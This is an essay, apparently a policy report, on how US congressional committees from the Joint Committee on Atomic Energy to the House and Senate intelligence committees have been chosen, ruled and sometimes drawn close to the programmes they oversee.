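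One observer whom the Congressional Research Service quotes credited the committee with Truman's decision, which is probably too generous. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that his own memorandum to his fellow AEC commissioners had started the debate. Truman was also following the advice of his National Security Council, and with a rival power newly armed, he might well have made the same choice without McMahon.

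The committee's handling of the scientific disagreement is more revealing than its share of the credit. The skeptics had good technical grounds. Teller's design looked increasingly unworkable in 1950, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in March 1951 (Wellerstein 2019, *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*). Oppenheimer recognized its promise immediately. The enthusiasts were right that the weapon was possible, as a test in November 1952 proved, but in 1949 they had no sound design to offer. A committee testing the program's claims would have wanted to know whether a sound design existed before urging a crash effort.

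The committee also wanted more bombs of the existing kind. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes congressional and military demands for more production in the summer of 1951. The size of the stockpile was secret, so few people outside the program could judge whether it was already large enough.

### William Borden and the staff

William Borden, the committee's executive director from 1949, had flown bombers in the war and written a book about a nuclear surprise attack. He wanted what he called "atomic abundance". According to the National Park Service's *People of the AEC*, he influenced McMahon to support the hydrogen bomb.

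In 1952 Borden's staff began to compile a secret history of the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein reports that its purpose was to show that the AEC, and Oppenheimer in particular, had neglected or even sabotaged the weapon, though the staff meant it to look like a neutral chronology of documents. Scientists in the Air Force and the AEC who favored the bomb regularly helped the staff. The physicist John Wheeler, who ran a hydrogen-bomb project at Princeton, became one of their most important confidential sources. Teller had helped less directly, by filling the official record with overly optimistic reports that the staff used as evidence.

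The Joint Committee's experience complicates the previous section's test of whether a committee consults anyone the agency did not suggest. Borden's staff consulted many such people without the knowledge of the AEC's leaders. But they went to the program's most committed supporters, who made them more certain of what they already believed.

The project ended in embarrassment. In January 1953 Wheeler lost six pages of the history on an overnight train to Washington. The pages contained some of the most sensitive facts about how the bomb worked, and the FBI never found them, even after taking the railway car apart. President Eisenhower rebuked the committee's leaders. McMahon, who had died in 1952, had apparently approved the history, and Representative Carl Durham allowed it to continue, but none of the other sixteen members seem to have known it existed. At a closed session that February,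 Senator Eugene Millikin asked Borden what had possessed him to do it. The committee dismissed Borden, and he had left by June.

On November 7, 1953, Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that, in his opinion, "more probably than not J. Robert Oppenheimer is an agent of the Soviet Union" (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). Some of his reasons concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communists before and during the war. Others were disagreements about policy, including Oppenheimer's work to slow the hydrogen bomb and his opposition to producing more bomb material, obtaining more uranium and developing nuclear submarines, aircraft and power plants. Borden treated a scientist's doubts about the size and direction of the program as signs of disloyalty.

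Borden's letter offered no new evidence, but Lewis Strauss, who had become chairman of the AEC that July, took it to Eisenhower, who ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and nuclear secrets. Oppenheimer contested the decision at a security hearing in 1954. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the chairman of the hearing board said it had no evidence that Oppenheimer had acted as a spy. Oppenheimer lost his clearance anyway. Other scientists who advised the government could see that they might lose theirs if they opposed a favored weapon.

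Borden wrote the letter as a private citizen, not for the committee, on what he called his own "initiative and responsibility", and Wellerstein thinks he could never have sent it while he still worked for Congress. Frank Cotter, who worked for the committee after Borden left, disputed many of his points in an assessment for it, according to *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, the notes to Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But the committee's oversight work had made the letter possible. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Decision and Opinions* (1954), Commissioner Campbell noted that Borden had previously had access to the AEC's files and to FBI reports on Oppenheimer. Congress had given staff that access to check the program, and Borden used what he learned against the program's best-known critic.

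### Reactors, submarines and the committee's mission

From the mid-1950s the committee pushed civilian nuclear power just as hard. In 1955 it tried to speed up the reactor program, and from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the executive opposed. It refused to accept the White House's budget ceilings. Green and Rosenthal thought that without the committee the nation would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy and would have had less advanced technology.

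They meant this partly as praise. They saw a "positive sense of mission" as the committee's essence, and most of its members shared it. Members worked with the AEC while decisions were still open, so they were helping to run the program. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. People who have helped make a decision are poorly placed to judge it afterwards, and for most of this program nobody else in Congress could judge the decisions.

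Long service strengthened members' attachment to the program. They faced no term limit and did not have to give up another committee seat to join. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price were original members in 1946, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed Price as chairman and Holifield as a member twenty-eight years later. Such members knew the subject thoroughly, but judging the program also meant judging decades of their own work.

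Many members also had a local interest in the program. Fifteen of the thirty-seven who served between 1947 and 1960 came from the Mountain and Pacific states, a region that included the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington. Green and Rosenthal wrote that a member would naturally try to keep AEC contracts from bypassing his state. They found that regional balance on the committee kept rival blocs from forming, but a quarrel over who got a contract would not have reduced the total amount of contract work.

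The program's officials also cultivated the committee. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, joined in 1971 and said he was shocked by how close it was to the AEC and the Pentagon. He objected especially to the "most unbelievable influence" of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who promoted nuclear submarines and ships that cost billions of dollars. Rickover's influence looks like capture in the ordinary sense, whereas the AEC often deferred to the committee.

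### Fighting the agency without doubting the program

The committee fought the AEC repeatedly and hard, which is the case against calling it captured. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement". Between 1955 and 1958 the committee clashed with Strauss, who withheld information, saying he was also a confidential adviser to the president. Senator Clinton Anderson, who led the attack, believed that Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies. He also faulted Strauss for failing to defend Oppenheimer, which shows that the members did not all share Borden's opinions.

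Strauss declined another term in 1958. His successor, John McCone, had to assure the committee at hearings that he accepted its view of how to run the AEC before it would approve him. He would not have needed to do so if the AEC had captured the committee. McCone later worked with the committee even against the president's budget policies.

But most of these fights were about control of the program or its pace. The table shows what each side wanted in the main disputes.

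| Dispute | What committee members wanted | Did they doubt the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | A faster effort than the AEC's scientific advisers would support | No |
| AEC budgets, early years | More money than the House Appropriations Committee would give | No |
| Civilian reactors, from 1955 | Faster building, including projects the executive opposed | No |
| Strauss's secrecy, 1955–58 | Full information and a share in decisions | Not in itself |
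| Radioactive fallout, 1957 | Open testimony about effects on people | To some extent |
| AEC staff reorganization, 1973 | A say before the AEC acted | No |

The committee's disputes with the AEC can be sorted by what the agency could have done to end them. If building more, moving faster or consulting the committee earlier would have satisfied the members, they were in conflict with the agency but agreed with its program. Members who doubted the program would have been satisfied only by evidence that it was safe and necessary, or by a smaller program. A committee can be hostile to an agency's managers for years without asking whether the program is safe or necessary. A count of hearings, refusals and angry exchanges would rank this committee among the most independent in Congress, but it would not show whether members questioned the program.

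The fallout hearings are the best evidence that the committee was skeptical of the program. Holifield, as chairman of a special subcommittee on radiation, announced ten days of open hearings on the effects of fallout from nuclear tests. In his letter to participants, included in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man* (1957), he wrote that the problem had become a serious concern to Congress and the public. The hearings put information about one of the program's harms on the public record, as adversarial oversight requires. But in the letter Holifield presented them as a way to improve understanding and did not suggest that the tests should stop. Fallout was also unusual among the program's effects because it reached people with no connection to the program, so the public had already begun to ask questions.

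Disputes over information have some value even when both sides support the program. If Strauss had won, the committee would have known less, and a later, more skeptical committee would have inherited the precedent. But the committee did not use its victory to better inform the rest of Congress.

### What the rest of Congress could judge

The joint committee saw restricted data that other committees could not. Senator Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were or how the Pentagon bought them. He sought a seat on the joint committee after the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept such weapons abroad. Members without his seniority and committee seats had little chance of finding out.

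The committee's procedures made its advice harder to question. It sent identical reports to both chambers, so neither received a competing proposal from its own committee. Hosmer said that members made "every effort" to write a report they could all accept and issued separate views only when they disagreed on fundamentals. When the committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it, even over strong objections from the administration. The committee and the executive settled many important questions in private, so those questions never reached a floor debate.

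The two parties had nearly equal numbers on the committee, and the senior members of both approved its professional staff. Those rules protected the minority party but did little for minority opinions, because leading members of both parties wanted the program to grow. The 1946 law that created the committee told members to report to their chambers "from time to time". In 1974 Congress passed a bill, now among the papers of the Ford Library, requiring formal annual reports.

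### Loss of powers and abolition

The committee weakened as civilian reactors spread and its subject became less secret. Power plants were built near people, and groups worried about safety could read about them, organize and lobby. These groups argued that the AEC could not both promote and regulate nuclear power. By the early 1970s some committee members had doubts as well, and others wanted to turn the committee into one on energy in general. These divisions reduced its influence. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized its staff without consulting the committee, which was used to having the final say, and the reorganization stood.

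In 1974 Congress replaced the AEC with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an energy research agency. That autumn the House assigned its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear programs. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the committee of its powers in January 1977. Newspapers attributed the move to liberals who wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to health and the spread of weapons. The Congressional Research Service dates the committee's abolition to August 5, 1977, three weeks after the House created HPSCI. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) shows that a law of September 20 repealed the statute that authorized the committee.

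The committee lacked several safeguards that Congress and other legislatures have since tried. It had no term limits, no staff who answered to individual members, and no duty to brief colleagues in any detail. The 1946 law did not stop legislators from voting on plants in their own states. These missing rules may not fully explain the committee's enthusiasm. Symington's experience gives some support for rotating members, since as a newcomer he saw at once what long-serving members had accepted. But he had joined because the military had already refused him information, and new members who shared the committee's commitment to the program would have changed nothing.

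Cold War politics could also explain much of the committee's behavior. Presidents, the armed forces and probably most of Congress wanted a large nuclear arsenal, so members may have sincerely agreed with the program from the start. It is impossible to know whether a more skeptical committee would have changed the outcome, and hard to prove even now that the arsenal was larger than necessary. But the committee's history shows that full information, expert staff and control over money are not enough to make a committee skeptical. It had all three, and its senior staff used the information to help the program's most ambitious supporters.

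That record bears on the 9/11 Commission's proposal for an intelligence committee modeled on the joint committee, and on similar ideas for artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2004 that one small panel with such powers might encourage "group think", and doubted that Congress could recreate the committee's strength. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress block executive actions without passing a law. Today's legislators may also be less willing to defer to a few colleagues. The original committee never operated while different parties controlled the House and Senate, so it is unclear whether its members from the two chambers would still have agreed.

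## Who picks the members and what the minority can do

The history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suggests that the choice of members matters at least as much as the balance between parties. Party leaders choose the members of both US intelligence committees. In the House, the Speaker makes most of the choices. In the Senate, the leaders of the two parties divide them, and the minority has more power than in the House once members are seated.

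### How members get their seats

For an ordinary House committee, each party's steering committee of leaders and elected members nominates colleagues, the full party caucus votes on the nominations, and the House approves them by resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. HPSCI is a select committee, and Rule I of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* lets the Speaker appoint the members of all select committees. The Speaker may also remove members or add new ones at any time after that. By custom the minority leader proposes the minority's members, but the Speaker can refuse them.

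SSCI's eight reserved seats go to one senator from each party on each of the four committees, according to The Washington Times' *Senate Intelligence Committee*. The party leaders fill the remaining seats. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004), the majority has a margin of one vote, however large its lead in the Senate. The present split is nine to eight, so one Republican voting with all the Democrats can decide a vote. On HPSCI, which has fifteen Republicans and twelve Democrats, two Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Republicans won barely more than half of the House seats in 2024, so their share of the committee was larger than their share of the chamber.

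Serving on other committees has mixed effects on a member's independence. A senator who also sits on Armed Services or Appropriations hears about military programs from other witnesses and can compare accounts. But that senator may also have spent years supporting the budgets of the agencies that run those programs. House rules also include a preference for HPSCI to have members from the corresponding House committees.

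Senators from each party elected SSCI's chairman and vice chairman until the 2004 resolution let the majority leader choose the chairman and the minority leader choose the vice chairman. The resolution also ended the committee's limit on length of service. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* (2004) describes it as part of a set of reforms that followed the 9/11 Commission's report. A chairman who owes the post to the majority leader has a reason to avoid embarrassing a president of that leader's party, but the vice chairman is chosen by the other party's leader.

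A president who wants a gentler committee would find it much easier to persuade a Speaker of the same party to appoint agreeable members and a loyal chair than to win over the members one by one.

### The House committee since 2017

In 2017 both intelligence committees were investigating Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. That March, Devin Nunes, the California Republican who chaired HPSCI, viewed intelligence reports on the White House grounds and described them to reporters and President Donald Trump before telling the committee's Democrats. He stepped aside from the Russia inquiry in April while the House Ethics Committee examined whether he had disclosed classified information. The Ethics Committee cleared him in December.

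The following month his staff finished a four-page memo accusing the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading the foreign-intelligence surveillance court when they sought warrants to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. A House rule lets HPSCI vote to publish classified information unless the president objects within five days. On January 29, 2018, the committee voted along party lines to publish the memo, and the majority refused to publish the Democrats' reply at the same time. The FBI said publicly that the memo left out important facts, but Trump approved its release, and it appeared on February 2. The committee later voted unanimously to release the reply, but the White House held it back until the Democrats had removed some passages, and it came out on February 24.

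Both memos were partly wrong. The Democrats maintained that officials had not abused the surveillance process or withheld important information from the court, but in December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal investigator, found seventeen significant errors or omissions in the Page applications. He also found that the FBI had an adequate basis for opening its wider investigation, and found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused it to do so. The Republican memo suggested that the court knew nothing of the political origins of some of the evidence, although a footnote in the application had mentioned the likely political motive behind it.

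The episode suggests that partisanship can help oversight as well as harm it. While defending President Trump, Nunes attacked two agencies run by Trump's own appointees and exposed a real failure that years of quiet, cooperative oversight had missed. The Democrats' reply added facts he had left out, and in July 2018 the government released redacted copies of the applications. But each party had chosen its evidence to help or hurt Trump, and outsiders could not tell which account to believe until someone outside the committee had read the files.

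Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, chaired the committee for the next two Congresses, according to Ballotpedia's *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*. In September 2019 the acting DNI withheld a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Schiff subpoenaed it, and the administration handed it over later that month. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. A chair from the president's own party would have been far less likely to issue that subpoena.

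When Republicans regained the House in January 2023, the minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, named Schiff and another California Democrat, Eric Swalwell, to return to HPSCI. Speaker Kevin McCarthy refused to appoint them. He accused Schiff of misleading the public about Trump and Russia. He called Swalwell a security risk because a suspected Chinese agent had cultivated him years earlier, although the FBI had not accused Swalwell of wrongdoing. McCarthy could refuse without anyone's consent, but Republicans needed a vote of the whole House to remove a third Democrat, Ilhan Omar, from the Foreign Affairs Committee, an ordinary committee. They won the vote 218 to 211, arguing that Democrats had set the precedent in 2021, when a Democratic House removed two Republicans from their committees.

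McCarthy's decision deprived the minority of its most experienced member, the committee's previous chair. It also showed future ranking members (a ranking member is a House committee's senior minority-party member) that a Speaker they had angered could keep them off the committee in the next Congress.

Two years later, in January 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson removed the chair, fellow Republican Michael Turner of Ohio, and gave the post to Rick Crawford of Arkansas. Turner, who had supported military aid to Ukraine and the renewal of a major surveillance power, also lost his seat on the committee. He said Johnson had cited concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's residence in Florida. Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision and said the committee needed a fresh start.

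Turner's removal may matter more than the Democrats' exclusion, because the chair controls most of what HPSCI does. If Turner's account is right, a president-elect helped choose the person who would oversee his intelligence agencies. If Johnson's is right, the Speaker acted for ordinary reasons, but a new chair could still take the removal as a warning. Turner's support for the surveillance power put him closer to the agencies than to many members of his party. No public evidence suggests that an intelligence agency sought to remove him, Schiff or Swalwell. The pressure came from party politics, which theories of capture by an agency do not cover well.

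### The Nvidia interviews

Suppose the chief executive of a major chip company resigns after the press reports his affair with a former executive of a foreign cloud company who, according to US officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The board reinstates him eleven days later, after the president lobbies for him. Congress wants to know how the company's restricted chips reached China and whether the affair endangered national security.

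HPSCI was to question Huang on December 1 together with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House's select committee on China. The day before, the majority withdrew HPSCI from the hearing. Drozdiak and Birnbaum reported in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing* that only the top Republican and top Democrat on each of the other two committees would ask questions. Jim Himes, HPSCI's senior Democrat, blamed Crawford and argued that members who received regular intelligence briefings were well placed to ask how the chips had gotten past export controls.

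Crawford said he would be deeply concerned if a member appeared to hint at classified knowledge in an unclassified setting, which sounds like a sensible reason for a cleared committee. A Republican spokesperson said HPSCI would hold its own hearing on classified matters, according to the International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). Other Republicans were divided. Ann Wagner, a member of the committee, called its absence "disgraceful" but understood that a classified hearing for all members would follow. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had already said Congress should question the FBI before bringing in Nvidia.

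But a Democratic spokesperson said that Crawford had not yet formally requested the classified interview he was offering as a substitute. He made the request on December 2, the day after the other committees had questioned Huang, and proposed December 9. His letter, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Summoned For December 9 US House Intelligence Hearing*, said the aim was "to improve our understanding of the IC's [intelligence community's] engagement with NVIDIA". That is a proper subject for HPSCI, and perhaps one that only it could pursue in detail. Himes had meanwhile met Huang separately, which angered the chairman, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026).

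The fear of leaks may have been genuine, but Crawford could also have addressed it by letting Himes attend under agreed limits or by having the committee's lawyers review questions beforehand. The ranking member could object to the decision but could not stop it, and the public could not judge whether the classified risk was serious.

Members of a president's party can evidently be tough on someone he protects. The Republicans who did question Huang joined Democrats in keeping him under oath for nearly twelve hours, although Trump had defended him. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of Foreign Affairs, spoke afterwards of a "willful blindness" to national security, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). But Huang is a company executive, and the lawmakers could release a transcript and let the public judge them. HPSCI's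 members would question him in secret, mainly about what the agencies had known.

### What the Senate committee's rules add

HPSCI's rules often require the chair to consult the ranking member before acting, as they do for Crawford's power over investigations. House committees can adopt a stricter rule that bars the chair from acting without the ranking member's concurrence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*.

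The table compares the House and Senate intelligence committees' rules for the 2025–27 Congress. The rules come from the *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, the *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (Congressional Record, 2025), and the House's general rules on special meetings.

| Decision | HPSCI | SSCI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an investigation | The chair must approve, after consulting the ranking member | At least five members must ask the chairman or vice chairman to authorize it |
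| Ending an investigation | The chair may end it after notifying the ranking member | The rule on investigations gives the chairman no such power |
| Authorizing a subpoena | The chair, after consulting the ranking member, or a committee vote | The committee; the chairman or vice chairman may then issue it |
| Putting a witness under oath | The chair may require it | The chairman or vice chairman may require it |
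| Forcing a meeting the chair does not want | A majority of the committee | Five members, if the chairman has not called one within seven days |
| Limiting members' access to documents | The chair may agree to a written request from the executive, after consulting the ranking member | Every member has access to all material at all times |

The last row matters most for a very secret program. HPSCI's members normally see everything the committee receives, but the executive can ask the chair to restrict certain material, and the chair can do so over the ranking member's objection. So an agency would need only one friendly chair to keep a skeptical member from reading a file the committee already holds. SSCI's rule protects each senator's access to whatever reaches the committee, but it cannot make an agency send anything.

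SSCI's vice chairman has more authority than an ordinary ranking member. Under the U.S. Senate manual, the vice chairman acts for an absent chairman, so a minority senator presides even if majority members are in the room. The chairman and vice chairman must normally agree before anyone on the committee shares classified material outside the usual official channels. A single senator is a quorum for hearing sworn testimony, while HPSCI needs two members, at least one from the majority. The vice chairman can also require an oath, and the Iran-contra denials showed why that power is useful.

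SSCI's five-member rule bars the committee from starting an investigation unless at least five members have asked for one. It does not require the committee to start one when they have, so it does not give the minority a right to an investigation, although people sometimes describe it that way. Eight minority senators can easily supply five signatures, and the rule lets them take the request to their own vice chairman, who could presumably approve it and assign minority staff. But the committee must authorize subpoenas, which usually takes a majority vote, so the majority could limit the inquiry to documents the agencies chose to supply.

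The executive might also refuse to cooperate. Justice Department lawyers argued in 2017 that individual members of Congress, including ranking members, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee has delegated it to them. On that view, an agency can choose whether to answer a letter from the minority.

### The fight over prewar Iraq intelligence

SSCI's minority tested these limits after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American forces failed to find the weapons of mass destruction that the Bush administration had described. That June the chairman, Pat Roberts of Kansas, and the vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV of West Virginia, agreed to review the agencies' work. Democrats also wanted to know how the president and his officials had used the intelligence to argue for war, but Roberts resisted.

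In a memo leaked in November 2003, Democratic staff suggested cooperating with the majority for as long as that was useful and then starting an independent inquiry under the committee's rules. They warned that the minority could use this option only once. Republicans said the memo proved that Democrats were using intelligence for the 2004 election, and the majority leader, Bill Frist, suspended the committee's work on the inquiry in protest. The rule gave the minority some leverage because the threat of an independent inquiry worried the majority, but Democrats also lost the appearance of neutrality.

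The committee agreed in February 2004 to examine whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence, but it left that question to a second phase, after the November election. Its first report, issued unanimously in July 2004, found that most of the major judgments in the agencies' October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. Work on the second phase then almost stopped, and Roberts said in March 2005 that it was on the back burner.

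On November 1, 2005, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, invoked a Senate rule that lets two senators force the chamber into closed session without a vote. Senators argued for about two hours. Frist accused the Democrats of hijacking the Senate, and Roberts said the work was already under way. Before the session ended, the two sides agreed that six senators, three from each party, would report on the second phase's progress by November 14.

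The maneuver worked because it took up the majority's time and brought it unwelcome publicity. Reid needed no secret information, only to show that a committee whose work the public could not see had promised a report and not delivered it. His power came from the rules of the full Senate, so a committee chairman could not take it away. House members have no equivalent power. Any member may ask HPSCI to bring a matter to the House's attention, but the committee decides by recorded vote whether to request a closed session.

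Even so, the most contested part, the report on officials' public statements, took more than two more years. The committee published two other reports in September 2006 and another in May 2007, but this one did not appear until June 2008, when Democrats had controlled the Senate for almost a year and a half and Rockefeller was chairman. The committee approved it ten to five, with two Republicans joining the Democrats. The report found that intelligence had generally supported many of the statements about weapons but not those suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Minority rights had let Democrats keep the question open and force a timetable, but they gained control of the report by winning an election.

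### Whether bipartisanship protects a committee

Experienced overseers often say that an intelligence committee works best when its parties cooperate, and the two Russia investigations support them. HPSCI's majority ended its inquiry in March 2018 and reported that it had found no evidence of collusion between Trump's campaign and Russia, while the Democrats published their own account. SSCI, with a Republican majority and a Republican in the White House, kept working under its chairman, Richard Burr, and vice chairman, Mark Warner. It produced five volumes, the last in August 2020 after a vote of fourteen to one. That volume described, in nearly a thousand pages, extensive contacts between the campaign and Russians. Readers could trust it more because senators who disagreed about Trump had accepted the same facts.

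Cooperation in that case helped members reach an unwelcome finding, but on Iraq it also helped them postpone one. The unanimous July 2004 report criticized the agencies, which both parties were willing to do, but left out how the president used the agencies' work, because the parties disagreed about it. Members who insist on unanimity will tend to drop whatever divides them, and people outside a secret committee may not learn what was dropped.

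A committee can be independent of the president's party without being independent of the program it oversees. Party conflict can make members more independent of the president's party by giving at least some of them a reason to look for failures, as Nunes and Schiff both did, but that reason disappears when the other party's president leaves office. If both parties admire the program, as they did atomic weapons, party conflict does nothing to make the committee independent of it. A secret effort to beat a rival country to a powerful technology might well have the same broad support.

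SSCI's rules are a partial answer, since they allow senators to cooperate but don't require it. A vice chairman who can preside, require an oath and see every document has less to lose from a quarrel than a ranking member who mostly has a right to be consulted. The rules still help only if the minority wants to use them. Five senators from both parties could force a meeting, but they would have no reason to ask for one if they trusted the program.

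### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Speaker-designate Jeffries will appoint HPSCI's members and choose its chair, and Himes is the obvious candidate. The new chair would gain the powers that Crawford used over Himes's objections, including the power to start and end investigations and to authorize subpoenas alone. Himes has said that the committee will pursue the Nvidia questions "next year and beyond".

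HPSCI adopts its rules anew in each Congress, so the new majority could require the ranking member's agreement for more decisions or adopt a version of SSCI's access rule. Parties rarely give up power they have just won, and Democrats would be doing so while facing a president they distrust. The House would also have to renew the chairs' authority to order depositions. According to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), the House extended that authority only for the present Congress, and a subpoena can be enforced only if the full House authorizes it. Executive officials may still refuse to appear without the White House's permission. The commerce secretary agreed to a December interview about Nvidia only after the White House allowed it, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*.

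SSCI will change less. The Democrats will hold the one-vote margin, and the Republican leader will choose a vice chairman with the same rights Warner has now. Five Republicans will be able to force a meeting, as five Democrats can today.

More hearings in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that either committee had become more independent of the agencies, since a new majority facing the other party's president would have strong reason to investigate anyway. The subjects of the hearings would be better evidence. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about an "assault on the intelligence community". Investigating political interference with the agencies would be legitimate oversight of the president, but the committees would also be defending the agencies. Members could spend two years challenging the White House while asking few hard questions about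 the secret programs.

Unless the House changes its rule, Jeffries will also be able to refuse any Republican the new minority leader proposes for HPSCI, the same power McCarthy used against Schiff and Swalwell.

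## The Senate's eight-year limit and its repeal

Party leaders choose who joins SSCI, but from 1976 to 2004 they could not normally keep a senator there for more than eight years in a row. The House put a similar limit on HPSCI. The Senate then repealed its limit, while the House kept its own. This allows a rare comparison between a committee with this guard against capture and one that has given it up.

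### Why senators had to leave

SSCI replaced an arrangement under which a few senior senators oversaw the CIA for as long as they held their committee posts. The Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026) describes rare, closed, unrecorded meetings that typically only the chairman and the CIA director attended. Abraham Ribicoff, the Connecticut Democrat who managed the 1976 resolution on the Senate floor, said during the hearings that senators sometimes became more "part of the establishment" the longer they stayed. He defended the eight-year limit as a way to stop members from acquiring "a vested interest in the intelligence community" and becoming its "apologists". Time's *A Watchdog at Last* likewise said the limit would prevent "cozy relationships between the watchers and the watched".

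Late changes to the resolution gave reformers more reason to want rotation. The draft reserved eight of seventeen seats for the four committees with a stake in intelligence, including Armed Services and Appropriations, whose earlier oversight had been lax. The other nine seats were for senators from outside those committees. Howard Cannon, the Nevada Democrat who chaired the Rules Committee, proposed cutting the total to fifteen and opening the remaining seven seats to any senator, so that the four committees would always have a majority. Lowell Weicker, a Connecticut Republican, objected that their record was an "unmitigated disaster", but he lost by 75 votes to 17 (Raiford 1976, *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The old committees would still supply most of the members, but a term limit would prevent any one senator from staying indefinitely.

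Senators arrived at the eight-year limit by bargaining. An early bill by Senator Church would have limited both members and professional staff to six years, and Ribicoff's committee adopted both limits. The Rules Committee then dropped the staff limit. Negotiators agreed on nine years for senators, but Cannon introduced the compromise with ten, because aides had pointed out that a nine-year limit would expire in the middle of a two-year Congress. Ribicoff and Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican who had preferred six years, insisted on the agreed nine, and Cannon accepted it. Percy later proposed eight, and the Senate agreed. In the exchanges that Raiford reprints, nobody claimed to know how long it takes an overseer to grow too close to an agency.

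The rule, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, barred senators from "more than eight years of continuous service" on the committee, not counting the few months of 1976. It also set a goal that, "to the greatest extent practicable", a third of the members appointed in each Congress from 1981 on be senators who had not served on it in the previous Congress. The goal was stricter than the limit, because if five of fifteen seats change hands every two years, members stay for six years on average.

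At first, senators left the committee faster than either provision required. Only five of the fifteen founding members were still on the roster in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rules of Procedure for the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1981), although nobody could reach the limit before January 1985. Several of the others had lost elections. The limit probably mattered most for members with safe seats and a strong interest in the subject, who are also the most likely to become experts or grow friendly with the agencies.

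Supporters of rotation also argued that it spreads knowledge. Members of a cleared committee cannot tell their colleagues what they have learned, but they can use it in later debates. *IC21*, a 1996 study of the intelligence agencies by the staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, made this argument and counted about twenty former members then in the House, including three former chairmen. The effect could be larger in the Senate, where five new members every two years would make twenty-five in a decade, a quarter of the chamber. However, former members lose access to new material, so their knowledge of how the agencies work dates from when they left.

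### The case against the limit

Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, told Ribicoff's committee in 1976 that rotation was an assault on seniority and expertise. That January, however, he had written to a colleague that the country was better off if senators knew little about the CIA's activities. He then joined SSCI as a founding member and was its chairman by 1981. A term limit could ensure that he eventually left the committee, but it could not stop the Senate from appointing someone who had opposed creating it. Better-informed critics of rotation made a stronger case, which depends on three premises.

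**Members need a long time to learn the subject.** IC21 concluded that members spent a significant part of a six- or eight-year term mastering the complicated relations among the agencies and their separate budget procedures. Bob Graham estimated that learning the basics took half of an eight-year term. By that estimate, if every member stays eight years and the terms are evenly staggered, half the committee is still learning at any time. If a third of the members leave every two years, as the Senate intended, and each stays six years, only a third have passed their fourth year. If members stay sixteen years, three-quarters have passed that point.

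The arithmetic is sound, but it includes only the benefits of learning. Members who learn mainly from the agencies may also absorb the agencies' outlook. Longer terms are less risky when members can learn from others, such as committee staff or outside experts.

Intelligence officials can outlast the members of Congress who oversee them. Edward Boland chaired HPSCI from its creation until 1985, and IC21 counted six chairmen in the eleven years after that. This turnover made consistent oversight harder and left continuity to the staff. A career intelligence officer who dislikes a chairman's questions can wait for the next chairman. But the agencies' leaders changed nearly as often. The CIA had five directors in the same period. The officials who outlasted the committee's members were mostly career employees, and the committees also had career staff, who faced no term limit.

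In 1976, Senator Robert Taft Jr., an Ohio Republican, predicted that busy senators would rely on the staff, who would become "the actual, functional working committee" and would be under less control than they should be. His worry applies with or without term limits, because a senator with too many other duties will depend on staff after twenty years on the committee as well as after two.

IC21 also blamed the limits for inexperience, noting that eleven of HPSCI's nineteen members were new in the Congress that began in 1993. But a limit of four two-year terms, evenly staggered, would replace only about five of the nineteen in each new Congress. Terms that happened to expire together may explain some of the difference, and the 1992 elections, which brought an unusually large number of new representatives to the House, probably explain some.

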